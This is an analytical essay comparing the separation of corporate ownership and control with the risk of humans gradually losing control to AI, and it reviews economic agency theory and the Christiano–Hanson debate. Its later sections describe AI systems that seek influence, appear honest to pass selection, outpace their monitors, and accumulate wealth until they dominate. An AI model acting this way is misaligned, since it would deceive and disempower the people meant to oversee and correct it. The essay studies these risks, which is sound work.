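# The separation of ownership and control as a precedent for humans losing control to AI

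## Shareholders, managers and the cost of delegation

Ownership and control are separated when the people who own a company's shares do not decide what the company does. Salaried managers make those decisions, including how much to pay the owners in dividends, and a large company can have hundreds of thousands of owners. Many of the largest American companies worked this way by the 1920s, and lawyers and economists have argued ever since about how much the arrangement costs the owners and what keeps the cost down. This history is also relevant to the newer question of whether people who hand decisions to AI systems would keep the power to correct them.

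### Shares, boards and votes

A share is a claim on a slice of a company. Its holder receives the same slice of any dividend, can sell the share at the market price, and can usually vote. The holder cannot demand the money back from the company or give anyone in it an order. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which applies to most large American companies because they incorporate in that state, puts the business under the direction of a board of directors. Shareholders elect the board, usually once a year, the board appoints the chief executive, and the executives run the company. In return for their powers, directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders, as the state explains in Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*. Strine (2010), a Delaware judge, compared the arrangement to a republic, since shareholders choose representatives and can veto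 transactions that would end or transform the company, but do not vote on every management decision.

The company sets a record date, and whoever owns shares on that date may vote them at the shareholder meeting. Few shareholders attend, and most vote by proxy. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, explains in its guide *Shareholder Voting* that voting by proxy means authorising someone else, often a member of the company's management, to cast their votes as they have marked them on a card. Most American investors hold their shares through a broker, so they tell the broker how to vote and the broker casts the votes.

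*The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) describes the three choices open to a small shareholder in the 1920s: stay away from the meeting, attend and cast a vote that counted for almost nothing, or sign a proxy giving the vote to a committee chosen by the managers. That committee then elected the board, so managers could "virtually dictate their own successors". The nearest parallel Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope selects the cardinals and the cardinals select the next Pope.

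The owners put up with this because each small shareholder had little to gain from challenging managers. Suppose someone owns one ten-thousandth of a company and suspects that an executive is wasting its money. A few weekends with the accounts would expose the waste and make the company worth $1 million more, but the investigator's share of that gain would be only $100. The other shareholders would get the remaining $999,900 without doing any of the work. Unless the investigator values those weekends at less than $100, it makes sense not to look, and every other small shareholder faces the same choice. Voting does not solve the problem either. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) points out that a small shareholder, like a single voter in a national election, has a trivial effect on the result. Lawyers call such shareholders "rationally apathetic". When they vote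 at all, they usually approve whatever the company recommends, according to *On the Rise of Shareholder Primacy, Signs of Its Fall*.

### The worry from Smith to Berle and Means

Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that the directors of joint-stock companies manage other people's money and will not watch over it as partners watch over their own, so "negligence and profusion" must always prevail. The passage first appeared in the third edition, at the end of 1784, according to the *Editor's Introduction* to the book. Alfred Marshall, the Cambridge economist, added in 1919 that managers also spend shareholders' money on their own comfort and prestige. The complaint had shifted from laziness to theft by 1927, when William Ripley of Harvard was warning President Coolidge of "honey-fugling, hornswoggling, and skullduggery" on Wall Street. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*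 (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made the first systematic count of who held power in the largest companies. They argued that owners had kept their interests in the enterprise but lost their powers over it to another group. If that group wanted money for itself, its interests were "often radically opposed" to those of the owners.

### What delegation costs

Berle and Means identified the problem but had no way to add up its costs. Jensen and Meckling (1976) supplied one in *Theory of the Firm*, and most later economics of the company builds on it. They start from a general relationship in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to act on its behalf and gives the agent some discretion. In a company, the shareholder is the principal and the manager is the agent. If both look after themselves, the agent will sometimes do things the principal would not have wanted,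 and preventing this costs money. The principal pays for monitoring, which for Jensen and Meckling includes budget limits, operating rules and pay policies as well as observation. The agent may pay for bonding, which means guaranteeing good conduct or compensation for bad conduct. Some divergence remains because, past a certain point, preventing it costs more than tolerating it. The principal's loss from this remaining divergence is called the residual loss. Agency cost is the sum of monitoring, bonding and residual loss.

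Their model centres on perks, ranging from thick carpets to "a larger than optimal computer to play with". A lavish office might cost the company 100 and be worth 40 to the manager who sits in it. A manager who owned the whole company would bear the full 100 and decline the office. A manager who owns 2 per cent bears only 2 and takes it. That manager gains 38 and the other shareholders lose 98, a net loss of 60.

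In general, if a perk costs the company *c* and is worth *b* to a manager who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, the manager takes it when *b* is greater than *s* × *c*, or equivalently when *s* is below *b*/*c*. For the office that threshold is 40 per cent, so only a manager with a larger stake will turn it down unprompted. Managers of large companies often own a percent or two, unless they founded or inherited the firm.

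Of the 98 that the other shareholders lose, 38 goes to the manager and 60 is lost to everyone. If the salary alone would have been enough to fill the job, the manager's 38 is an agency rent, which is what an agent earns beyond the pay needed to hire it, because the principal cannot observe or replace it perfectly.

Jensen and Meckling proved that, under certain conditions, a manager who sells shares to outsiders bears the loss instead of them. Suppose a founder owns the whole company, which is worth 1,000 without the office, and sells 98 per cent of it while staying on as manager. Trusting buyers would pay 980. Buyers who expect the office value the company at 900 and pay 882. The founder then has 882 in cash, a remaining stake worth 18 and an office worth 40, or 940 in all. A promise to forgo the office, if buyers believed it, would have left the founder with 1,000. The founder therefore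 bears the whole loss of 60 and would gain by paying any smaller amount for a guarantee that buyers trusted. Jensen and Meckling use this to explain why managers hire independent auditors even when no law requires it.

The same arithmetic shows why some agency cost is not a sign of failure. If an audit that prevents the office costs 10, shareholders and manager together are 50 better off with it. If it costs 70, they are better off tolerating the office. But the proof assumes that buyers estimate the manager's future conduct correctly on average. If a form of waste that no buyer foresaw appears ten years after the sale, the sale price will not have been discounted for it, and the shareholders who already hold the stock will bear the loss themselves.

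### Four problems and their remedies

Ma and Shleifer distinguish four agency problems: low effort; perks; excessive growth, where managers expand or diversify the company beyond what is profitable to gain power, fame or the higher salaries that come with size; and self-dealing, also called tunnelling, where those who control the company divert its wealth to themselves. Jensen and Meckling suspected that the most important conflict was over effort rather than perks, with managers no longer bothering to search for new ventures once their stake had shrunk.

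Ma and Shleifer's main point is that each problem needs its own corrective, meaning any rule, institution or market that pushes an agent's conduct back towards the principal's interests. The rule for the lavish office shows why. A dollar spent on perks may give the manager only a few cents' worth of pleasure, so the ratio *b*/*c* is small, and a modest shareholding or a bonus tied to results is enough to deter the spending. The same incentives reduce low effort, since a manager who shares in the results of hard work has a reason to work harder.

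A manager who self-deals gains almost as much as the company loses, so no stake short of the whole company removes the temptation. Berle and Means give the example of controllers who own 60 per cent of their company's shares and make $1 million by selling it property at an inflated price. They lose $600,000 as shareholders and still come out $400,000 ahead. Jensen and Meckling assume in their model that managers can't steal. They observe in a footnote that if managers could steal goods freely, the rate at which they turned the company's losses into their own gains would depend only on "the fence commission", the cut taken by a dealer in stolen goods. Incentives strong enough to stop self-dealing would be ruinously expensive, so Berle and Means looked to the courts. They concluded that the strength of the law was the only enforceable safeguard a shareholder had.

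Excessive growth is a harder case. Ma and Shleifer imagine a chief executive whose entire fortune is a 5 per cent stake, worth $50 million, in a billion-dollar company. Spending $100 million of the company's money on a worthless project would cost him $5 million, a tenth of his fortune, and it is hard to believe that he values a bigger empire that much. By this reasoning, even fairly small stakes deter very wasteful projects, because a manager's private benefit from a project does not grow in proportion to its cost. Jensen came to doubt that incentives were working. By 1986 he was arguing that incentive pay and boards served the managers they were supposed to discipline, and that shareholders needed dividends, debt and takeovers to get spare cash away from managers before they could invest it badly.

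None of these correctives can replace the others. Ma and Shleifer argue that where the law fails to stop self-dealing, outsiders will not buy small stakes, so founders and families keep control and there are no dispersed shareholders for incentive pay or takeovers to serve. Even where the law does stop self-dealing, managers can still legally build empires. Anyone who claims that "corporate governance works" therefore has to specify which problem and which remedy they mean.

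### Agency cost and disempowerment

Jensen and Meckling's theory covers what an agent takes while in office, but not whether the principal can remove the agent. They assume that all outside shares carry no votes, and in a footnote they leave the value of "the right to hire and fire the manager" for a future paper. The power to remove the agent marks the line between agency cost and disempowerment. A principal who bears an agency cost is poorer than it might be but remains in charge, while a disempowered principal can no longer change the agent's course, whatever that course is.

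Means recounts two episodes that fall on opposite sides of the line. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 per cent of the votes in the Standard Oil Company of Indiana, asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused, and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller wrote to the shareholders at his own considerable expense. The entire board backed Stewart, and the company declared a 50 per cent stock dividend during the contest. Four days before the election both sides were reportedly claiming victory. Rockefeller won with 59 per cent of all the votes outstanding, and Stewart left. An owner had removed a manager, though the result had been uncertain for months.

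Investors in the Pennroad Corporation could not mount such a contest. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad set up this $90 million company and placed its stock in a voting trust, in which trustees cast all the votes and investors hold certificates that entitle them only to payouts. Means wrote that the buyers became owners "without the power even as a group to control their own enterprise". Even if a Rockefeller among them had rallied every other holder, they could have changed nothing until the trust expired. Many states capped the life of such trusts, at ten years in New York, but trustees could arrange to renew them. At the Interborough Rapid Transit Company, a five-year trust could run for thirty years without the investors' consent.

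If trustees run a company honestly and well, its investors bear almost no agency cost but are still disempowered, so good returns are not evidence that the owners are in charge. These investors have no recourse if the trustees' conduct changes. Berle and Means described the extreme case, in which shareholders do not choose the management and cannot enforce any duty against it. Their shares then have value only through "the good nature or the good faith or the economic advantage" of the people in control.

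Most large companies of the period fell between Standard Oil of Indiana and Pennroad. Managers whose shareholders were numerous and scattered had no legal hold on their positions, and Means acknowledged that there was "always the possibility of revolt"; investors in the Childs restaurant chain had recently thrown out its management. But incumbents could charge their side of a proxy fight to the company, while challengers paid for their own, and the cost of reaching shareholders rose with their number. Disempowerment in this sense is greater the harder it is to remove the agent, and it can increase without anyone seizing control. Writers on AI describe gradual disempowerment in the same way, with humans losing influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation.

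## The argument from corporate history to AI

In the decades after the 1920s, law, boards, takeovers, incentive pay and large investors all put pressure on managers to serve shareholders again. To anyone who fears gradual disempowerment by AI, this history may look reassuring. The reassurance rests on four premises:

1. Dispersed shareholders lost control of large companies to managers whose interests differed from theirs.
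2. Correctives brought managers back towards the shareholders' interests.
3. Those correctives do not depend on managers being human.
4. People who delegate decisions to AI stand where the shareholders stood.

The conclusion is that people will also correct agency drift in AI, meaning a growing gap between what agents do and what their principals want.

This is an argument from analogy, so the conclusion could be false even if every premise were true, because a remedy that worked on one kind of agent may fail on the next. The premises are also vague. If "lost control" means only that managers took lavish offices and worked less hard, then the correctives reduced an agency cost, and their success is weak evidence about principals who can no longer dismiss their agents. If it means that shareholders were as helpless as the investors in Pennroad, their recovery would be a much better precedent,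 but a proponent would have to show that they were that helpless and that they recovered. The word "towards" also leaves open how far managers came back. The observation that modern companies mostly serve their owners doesn't establish how much control shareholders lost or how far managers came back, though it gives the argument much of its appeal.

The claim that correctives work on any agent is already disputed. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that AI agents with private information and goals of their own fit the economists' framework, and that economists long ago defined some of the deceptive behaviour that AI researchers have recently named. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also applies Jensen and Meckling's concept of agency costs to AI agents, but concludes that incentive pay does not work on them. *Governing AI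 Agents* (Kolt, 2025) likewise finds limits to the conventional remedies.

Legal scholars who compare AI with the company tend to make weaker claims than the four-premise argument. Weitzel, in *AI Governance as Corporate Governance*, observes that corporate theorists have worked for a century on what AI researchers call alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what people want. AI governance will not have a century, so Weitzel recommends borrowing from corporate theory. This is a reason to use the correctives, but it doesn't show that anyone will use them in time. Roberto Tallarita, a professor of corporate governance, is more pessimistic about the tools themselves. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he thinks that a safety-minded board would be too late to "pull the plug" on an uncontrollable AI, and that only governments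 can regulate risks of that size.

### Christiano's scenario

The debate closest to the four-premise argument began in March 2019, when the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in *What failure looks like* how people might lose control without a sudden attack by a malicious machine. Because machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, he expects it to make society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, while other goals fall behind. For example, a campaign can learn by trial and error what gets Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because there is no quick test for that.

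Companies would then keep reporting profits, but would earn more and more of them by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors would "own" shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded.

For a while people would notice such problems and fix them with better measures and ad hoc restrictions. Eventually the fixes would become too complicated for people to work out, so they would have to leave that work to AI systems too, which would again pursue something easy to measure. This challenges the corporate precedent because it implies that the fixes can also drift from what people want.

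Christiano also worries about AI systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that score well in training, and a system that sought influence would try to score well to be given more responsibility. If developers then favoured systems that seemed honest, they would reward systems for appearing honest, whether or not they were. Monitors could contain such systems only as long as they understood the systems better than the systems understood them, and if the monitors were also AI systems, they would be subject to the same selection. In the worst case, a war or a cyberattack sets off failures in many automated systems at once, and people cannot recover. Christiano concedes that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying or the agency problems of human institutions.

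### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied the following month in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He read Christiano as predicting that smarter agents would take so much more from their principals that the principals would end up catastrophically worse off. He said he knew of nothing in the large economic literature on agency that supported that prediction.

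Hanson finds it plausible that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity people delegate. Suppose delegation yields 100 and the principal loses 10 to agency problems. If better agents double the yield and the loss doubles too, the principal's net gain rises from 90 to 180. The principal would end up worse off than before only if the loss rose above 110, or from 10% of the yield to more than 55%.

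Economists have found many things that make agency problems worse, including hidden actions, noisy measures of results, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. Hanson points out that intelligence is not on the list. Most models assume a perfectly rational agent, and they still typically produce modest rents. He asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with abler ministers, let alone that the ablest possible ministers would be the worst choice. Hanson concludes that the burden of argument lies with those who say that AI is radically different. Even if they could meet it, he adds, they would still have to explain why anyone should work on the problem so long before knowing its details.

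If Hanson is right, economic theory supports the premise that correctives do not depend on managers being human. The agent in a principal-agent model consists of preferences, information and a set of possible actions, and the mathematics does not require it to be a person. But the principal in these models is usually just as rational as the agent. She knows what the agent could do, predicts how it would respond to each possible contract, and offers the one that suits her best. The models are therefore poor evidence about what happens when the agent reasons much better than the principal.

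Hanson had written that models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents existed and did not show huge added rents. Wei Dai, a participant in the online discussion, asked which models he meant, having found none on Google Scholar or in the five review papers that Hanson cited. *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects the exchange, also includes another reader's response that in all three papers Hanson had linked, either the agent was the limited party or both sides were equally limited.

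### Deposed monarchs

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, replied to Hanson with examples of real child monarchs. Edward V of England was twelve, the age in Hanson's example, when his protector deposed him in 1483, took the throne as Richard III and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, was ten when his main administrator removed him after 36 days.

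Armstrong argued that these cases differ from the economists' results because economists study agents under strong institutions. A fund manager who is willing to steal from clients may still take only a modest rent, because courts and police make theft dangerous. Where nobody can punish the agent, as at many royal courts, the agent may take everything. The modest rents that Hanson cites would then depend on institutions, and Armstrong did not think future institutions could be relied on to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents.

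A list of deposed children is a biased sample, as readers of Armstrong's post objected. Ministers and generals have overthrown plenty of adult rulers too. Finding out whether a weak principal is in more danger requires comparing how often children and adults lost their thrones, and Armstrong gave no such figures. Another of his cases, the Guangxu Emperor of China, shows why the comparison matters, because he came to the throne as a small child but was in his late twenties when the Empress Dowager Cixi put him under house arrest.

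The examples do show that an agent can remove the principal, a possibility that no measure of rents would capture. They also make the fourth premise harder to satisfy. Shareholders dealt with their managers under a state that the managers did not run, and its courts could order the managers to pay. People who delegate to AI are in the same position only if they keep institutions of that kind.

### What the economic models leave out

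Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous agency rents. He said no, because AI agents would earn ordinary rents, and people would probably be richer in absolute terms for employing them, much as Americans can gain from China's growth. But he argued that these rents would make AI agents collectively rich, leaving humans with a smaller share of influence over the future and a formidable opponent if the two sides came into conflict.

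In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said he was "kind of baffled" by an earlier version of this answer, because he had thought agency failure was the whole point of the scenario. If the real worry was redistribution of wealth, he did not see why AI would cause more of it, or cause it more suddenly, than other large social changes.

Under Christiano's clarification, most of the harm happens after the agent has done its job. Carlier and Davidson illustrate this with an agent who spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots the principal. Economists would not count the shooting as an agency rent, because their models calculate how much an agent can extract and leave out what the agent then does with the money.

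The size of the rents is uncertain. Complex and opaque tasks are hard to monitor, which raises rents, while competition lowers them, and AI agents are easy to copy and set competing against each other. In the comments on Carlier and Davidson's post, Dai asked why rival agents would not bid their rents down to nothing. They replied that this would require nearly perfect competition, but they weakened their claim that agents would inevitably extract some rents to say only that AI agents could.

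Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a system far more capable than its designers expected pursues its goal in a way they never imagined. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine asked to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Standard models cannot represent this mistake, because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. An economist could add the fatal reaction to the model and stipulate that the principal has not thought of it, but the disaster would then follow immediately from that assumption. Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist they consulted, suggested that this may be why economists give such cases little attention. He warned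 against taking the literature as evidence that such cases cannot happen.

After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Another economist, Takuro Yamashita, told them that such models are perfectly possible but that economists have mostly asked other questions, such as how a sophisticated firm exploits an individual's mistakes. Carlier and Davidson also call the models brittle, because small changes in the assumptions can completely alter the best contract. *Contract Theory*, a textbook they quote, acknowledges that economists have obtained very few general results about what good contracts look like.

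Carlier and Davidson gave less weight to Armstrong's objection. Most agency models do assume that courts enforce contracts, but the two argued that people who could not enforce their agreements with AI agents would quickly notice and stop using them. A commenter doubted this, because the losses might be small beside the benefits, and people who are getting richer have little reason to stop. Corporate history supports this doubt. Investors bought into Pennroad even though they would have no power over its managers.

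Hanson replied that he had only said who bore the burden of argument, and had never called the literature strong evidence against high rents. He wrote that critics can call any field's models brittle and limited, and that economists have thousands of such complaints to choose from. Real principals often fail to foresee what their agents might do, and he argued that if models that ignored this explained real agency problems badly, economists would have had strong reason to build better ones. He concluded that those who worry about AI should either explain why the principal's ignorance would be of a different kind or scale, or produce a model that shows the danger. Davidson accepted that the Bostrom and Yudkowsky scenario requires ignorance on a very different scale, and that this counts against it, but he thought such ignorance would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in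 intelligence.

Hanson is right that brittleness alone refutes nothing. The shortage of models with weak principals is a more specific problem, because the two sides disagree about whether a gap in ability between principal and agent is harmless or ruinous. Economists have hardly ever modelled that gap, so they can't tell us which it is. Corporate history may be better evidence here than the models, since small shareholders did know much less than their managers.

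### How small rents could compound

A little arithmetic shows how AI agents could become dominant without ever taking a spectacular rent. Suppose that they control 1 per cent of all wealth and that it grows at 8 per cent a year, while humans hold the other 99 per cent and their wealth grows at 3 per cent. The shares are equal after *t* years, where

1 × 1.08ᵗ = 99 × 1.03ᵗ, so *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.08/1.03) ≈ 97.

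For decades the change would be easy to ignore. AI agents would hold about 3 per cent of all wealth after 25 years and 10 per cent after 51. Humans would grow richer every year, and by the time the shares were equal they would have more than seventeen times their starting wealth. The difference in growth rates matters more than the starting point. If AI agents began with a tenth as much, the shares would be equal after about 146 years instead of 97, but if both sides' wealth grew at the same rate, the shares would never change.

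This example begins with a stock of wealth and adds no new rents. Suppose instead that both sides earn the same return, but AI agents also take 1 per cent of human wealth as rent each year and save all of it. Humans and AI agents would then hold equal shares after 68 years. With a rent of 0.1 per cent, this would take about 680 years, so the timing depends heavily on the size of ordinary rents, which Carlier and Davidson wanted economists to estimate.

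Both calculations assume that AI agents can own wealth, or at least control it securely. Hanson and Christiano agree that AI agents would not gain such ownership or control just by being productive. Hanson compares them to slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence, and thinks most of the wealth AI generates could likewise go to whoever owns the AI. Christiano thinks that on the current trajectory computers will not get rich just by becoming superhuman, and that if they do get rich, it will be through agency rents. Even then, an AI agent that its operators switch off after each task would have trouble keeping what it gained. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes one way AI agents could control wealth without legally owning it. The human owner of a company that AI agents run might find it worthwhile to pay them a salary by letting them use some of the company's assets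 for their own goals.

The gap in growth rates also depends on who owns the assets. If people owned those that grow at 8 per cent, their wealth would grow faster than 3 per cent. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that people would find it difficult to own these assets, because index funds hold established companies while most of the growth in an economic upheaval goes to new ones. It cites the landed aristocracies, which owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost their dominance. Readers disputed the history, and one noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another argued that humans would probably keep most of the capital if AI agents were fully loyal to their owners.

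The 3 per cent is what remains after people pay for what they consume, whereas the 8 per cent requires AI agents to reinvest nearly everything they earn. Human managers rarely do this for long because they spend much of their pay, and their heirs divide the rest when they die. An AI agent that needed only electricity and computing power could keep reinvesting indefinitely, unless a government taxed or confiscated its wealth. In the example, people would have about fifty years to do this before AI agents held a tenth of the total, provided that people still controlled the government.

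## Whether shareholders lost control

The claim that shareholders lost control to managers requires treating control as separate from both ownership and management. Means defined ownership as an interest in an enterprise from which the owner expects to benefit, management as the work of running it, and control as power over it. For example, a guardian controls a business that a child has inherited and owns. In his view, whoever actually has the power to choose a company's board of directors, or a majority of it, controls the company. That power usually comes from votes, though a bank can sometimes dictate policy to a company deeply in its debt.

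### Five kinds of control

Means distinguished five kinds of control. The simplest is almost complete ownership, as at the Ford Motor Company, where Henry Ford and his family held all the shares. Under majority control, one person or a small group owns more than half the shares and picks the board. The remaining shareholders have an interest in the company but almost no power over it.

People who own much less can get the same power through a legal device. Among very large companies, the most important device was the pyramid. A person might own just over half of a holding company that owns just over half of another, which in turn owns just over half of a railroad. That person controls the railroad with about an eighth of the investment in it. Each additional tier halves the fraction. The Van Sweringen brothers controlled eight major railroads, with combined assets of over $2 billion, on an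 investment of less than $20 million. Other controlling groups used voting trusts, as at Pennroad, or issued shares without votes.

A shareholder has minority control when they own less than half the votes but enough to attract proxies from scattered owners, as Rockefeller did at Standard Oil of Indiana. Under management control, no shareholder has a block large enough to attract those proxies, so the managers' own proxy committee elects the board. At the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, the largest shareholder at the end of 1929 was an association of its employees, with 0.34 per cent of the stock. The twenty largest shareholders together held 2.7 per cent, and no director or officer held as much as 0.1 per cent.

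Minority holders and managers have no legal right to cast most of the votes. But Means thought their control became more secure as a company's shares were spread among more owners, until only "a virtual revolution" could end it.

### How Means classified the 200 largest companies

Means applied these categories to the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929: 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial companies. Together they held nearly half of the country's non-financial corporate wealth. He classified the companies by who ultimately controlled them and reported each category's share of the 200 companies and of their combined wealth.

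| Ultimate control | Share of companies | Share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Minority owner | 23% | 14% |
| Majority owner | 5% | 2% |
| Almost complete ownership | 6% | 4% |
| In receivership | 1% | negligible |

Managers controlled fewer than half of the companies, but they tended to control the larger ones. Owners with half or more of the shares controlled only 11 per cent of the companies and 6 per cent of the wealth.

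Means had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies. For the rest he used newspaper reports and what he called "street knowledge", and he admitted that many of his percentages were based on careful guesses. He also used his judgment to separate minority control from management control, drawing the line at roughly 20 per cent of the votes, with exceptions, although Rockefeller had just won his proxy fight with less.

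In their book, Berle and Means classified 88 companies as under management control. According to Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, they based only 21 of these classifications on direct evidence that no shareholder held 20 per cent. Some of the others were doubtful cases in which they presumed that managers had control. The rest had a dominant shareholder that was itself a company under management control. If the managers of one railroad controlled a second railroad through a block of its shares, Berle and Means classified both as under management control. This makes sense if the question is whether any individual owner was in charge. But the second railroad's managers still answered to a large shareholder, so they did not have the freedom that the Pennsylvania Railroad's managers had.

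### Who lost control of AT&T

The favourite example in the 1932 book was AT&T, the telephone company. It had about 7,000 shareholders in 1900, 140,000 in 1920 and well over 400,000 by the time the book appeared. None held as much as 1 per cent of the shares, and Means found that the twenty largest together held 4.6 per cent.

Between 1905 and 1907 the financier Clarence Mackay bought about 5 per cent of AT&T, four times as much as the next largest owner held, and asked for a seat on the board. He pointed out that none of the eighteen directors owned more than 2,000 shares. But the directors voted the 36 per cent of the stock that the company held in its own treasury, and they also had shareholders' proxies. AT&T's president, Frederick Fish, refused Mackay's request, saying that each director had to serve "each and all of the stockholders". Mackay replied that by this logic it would be better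 if directors owned no stock at all.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulated telephones, later interpreted the episode as an owner losing control to managers. Lipartito and Morii, in *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History*, see it as a fight among powerful insiders. Mackay had his own telegraph company and wanted to connect AT&T to it. His rival, Western Union, already had five of the thirteen seats on the board of a large AT&T subsidiary, although it owned only 20 per cent of the stock. The banker T. Jefferson Coolidge, who had helped AT&T defeat another competitor, wrote that Mackay's interests were "opposed to ours". The managers who kept Mackay out were not independent of financiers either. In 1907 a group of bankers led by J. P. Morgan brought in a new president, Theodore Vail, and Morgan's large holding of convertible bonds gave him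 considerable influence over management.

Vail then set out to sell shares to small investors and paid them a steady dividend of 8 per cent. By 1921, 78 per cent of AT&T's shareholders owned 25 shares or fewer, and no investor could again threaten the management as Mackay had. Ownership of AT&T was thus dispersed partly because its managers wanted it to be. The small investors never had control to lose, because they bought their shares for the dependable income when other people already ran the company.

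Lipartito and Morii argue that Berle and Means worried less about lazy managers than about any group that used control to take wealth from the other shareholders. Often that group was made up of larger shareholders. In one case from the book, the New York Central Railroad took over a smaller line, and the line's minority shareholders complained that the New York Central was diverting traffic to its own tracks. The New York Central let the smaller line default on its bonds, and the receivership that followed wiped out the minority's shares. These investors were powerless against the New York Central, which was itself an owner of the line.

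AT&T was also unusual. Only ten companies had more than 100,000 shareholders around 1930, and the median for about 150 large companies was 19,000. A large number of shareholders did not prove that managers were in control. The Pennsylvania Railroad and General Motors each had between 189,000 and 197,000 shareholders in 1929, but in the late 1930s the twenty largest shareholders held 3 per cent of the railroad and 38 per cent of General Motors, where the du Pont family's chemical company had by far the biggest block.

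### Recounts from 1940 to 1974

A committee set up by Congress and President Roosevelt published a better count in 1940. It had legal powers to collect data and obtained the twenty largest shareholdings in each of the 200 largest non-financial companies. *The Holdings of Officers and Directors*, a chapter of this study by Raymond Goldsmith and colleagues, reports that in half of the companies' common stock issues, the officers and directors together held less than about 1.5 per cent. About one in six officers and directors owned no stock in their company.

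The study's findings on control, however, seemed to contradict Berle and Means. Only about 60 of the 200 companies had no visible centre of ownership control, though these included AT&T, General Electric and United States Steel. Families, groups of business associates or other companies controlled the other 140 or so, usually without a majority of the shares. In seven cases, Goldsmith and colleagues judged that a family had control with less than 10 per cent of the shares, mainly because its members were prominent in the management.

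Much of the disagreement comes from the way the two studies counted. Goldsmith and colleagues classified nearly 60 companies as controlled by other companies. About a dozen of these ultimately belonged to families or groups of associates. Berle and Means would have asked who controlled the parent. If managers controlled the parent in all of the remaining 45 or so cases, the number of companies under management control would rise from about 60 to about 105, or slightly more than half.

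The economist Robert Gordon re-examined the same data in 1945. He removed 24 companies, nearly all of them majority-owned by another corporation, which left 176. The original study had found a dominant group of shareholders in 118 of these. In 60 of those 118, however, the group held less than 30 per cent of the shares, and in 33 of the 60, two or more families or companies shared the holding. Gordon concluded that probably fewer than a third of the 176 companies were controlled by a small, compact group through its own shares.

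In 1966 Robert Larner repeated the Berle and Means count with data for 1963. Of the 200 companies, he found none under almost complete ownership, 5 under majority control, 18 under minority control, 8 under control by a legal device and 169, or 85 per cent, under management control. Larner counted a holding of 10 per cent as minority control, where Berle and Means had generally required 20. This made it harder for a company to count as management-controlled, so a looser definition does not explain the increase from 44 to 85 per cent. Some of the increase may reflect family holdings that Larner could not see. The disclosure rules covered directors, officers and anyone with 10 per cent, so relatives outside the company who held 4 per cent each might not have appeared.

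Other researchers of the period found more owners in control. Philip Burch, who used the financial press as well as official filings, judged in 1972 that families probably controlled 43 per cent of the 300 largest industrial companies and possibly another 16 per cent. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) points out that Burch and most other doubters of managerial control counted a 5 per cent holding as control, which is about the lowest reasonable threshold. Cheffins and Bank suspect that a 10 per cent threshold would have classed most of these companies as manager-controlled.

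The threshold can't be the whole explanation, and the choice of companies probably mattered too. Edward Herman also used 5 per cent and still found managers in control of 83 per cent of the 200 largest non-financial companies in 1974. His list, like Larner's, included railroads and utilities, where family ownership had been much less common than among industrial companies.

Berle came to think that the change had happened later than his book implied. Cheffins quotes him as writing in 1959 that shareholders usually still had working control of large enterprises in 1929, and that management control had since become "the norm". By 1950 at least three-quarters of the chief executives and board chairmen of large companies owned less than 1 per cent of the voting stock.

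### How unusual dispersed ownership was

Historians and economists have questioned whether dispersed ownership was ever typical. Leslie Hannah argued in 2007 that in 1900 ownership and control were more separate in London than in New York, where rich families still ran most big companies. Cheffins and Bank reply that Hannah understated the American stock market by counting only the 123 companies listed on the New York exchange, when investors could trade shares of 682 companies on exchanges across the country. In a sample of 40 large American companies from 1900, only five had a majority owner, and all five were industrial. In Britain, 14 of the 15 largest industrial companies still had a large shareholder in 1912. Hannah's work makes it doubtful that America led the world in separating ownership from control, but Berle and Means's claims about 1929 did not depend on that.

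Clifford Holderness raised a more direct challenge. In a random sample of 375 American companies from 1995, he found that 96 per cent had a shareholder with at least 5 per cent of the shares. In those companies, the largest block averaged 26 per cent. But his sample included companies of all sizes, and ownership is more dispersed in large ones. Another study found that 40 per cent of some 3,600 American companies, and 61 per cent of the largest 500, had no shareholder with 10 per cent or more.

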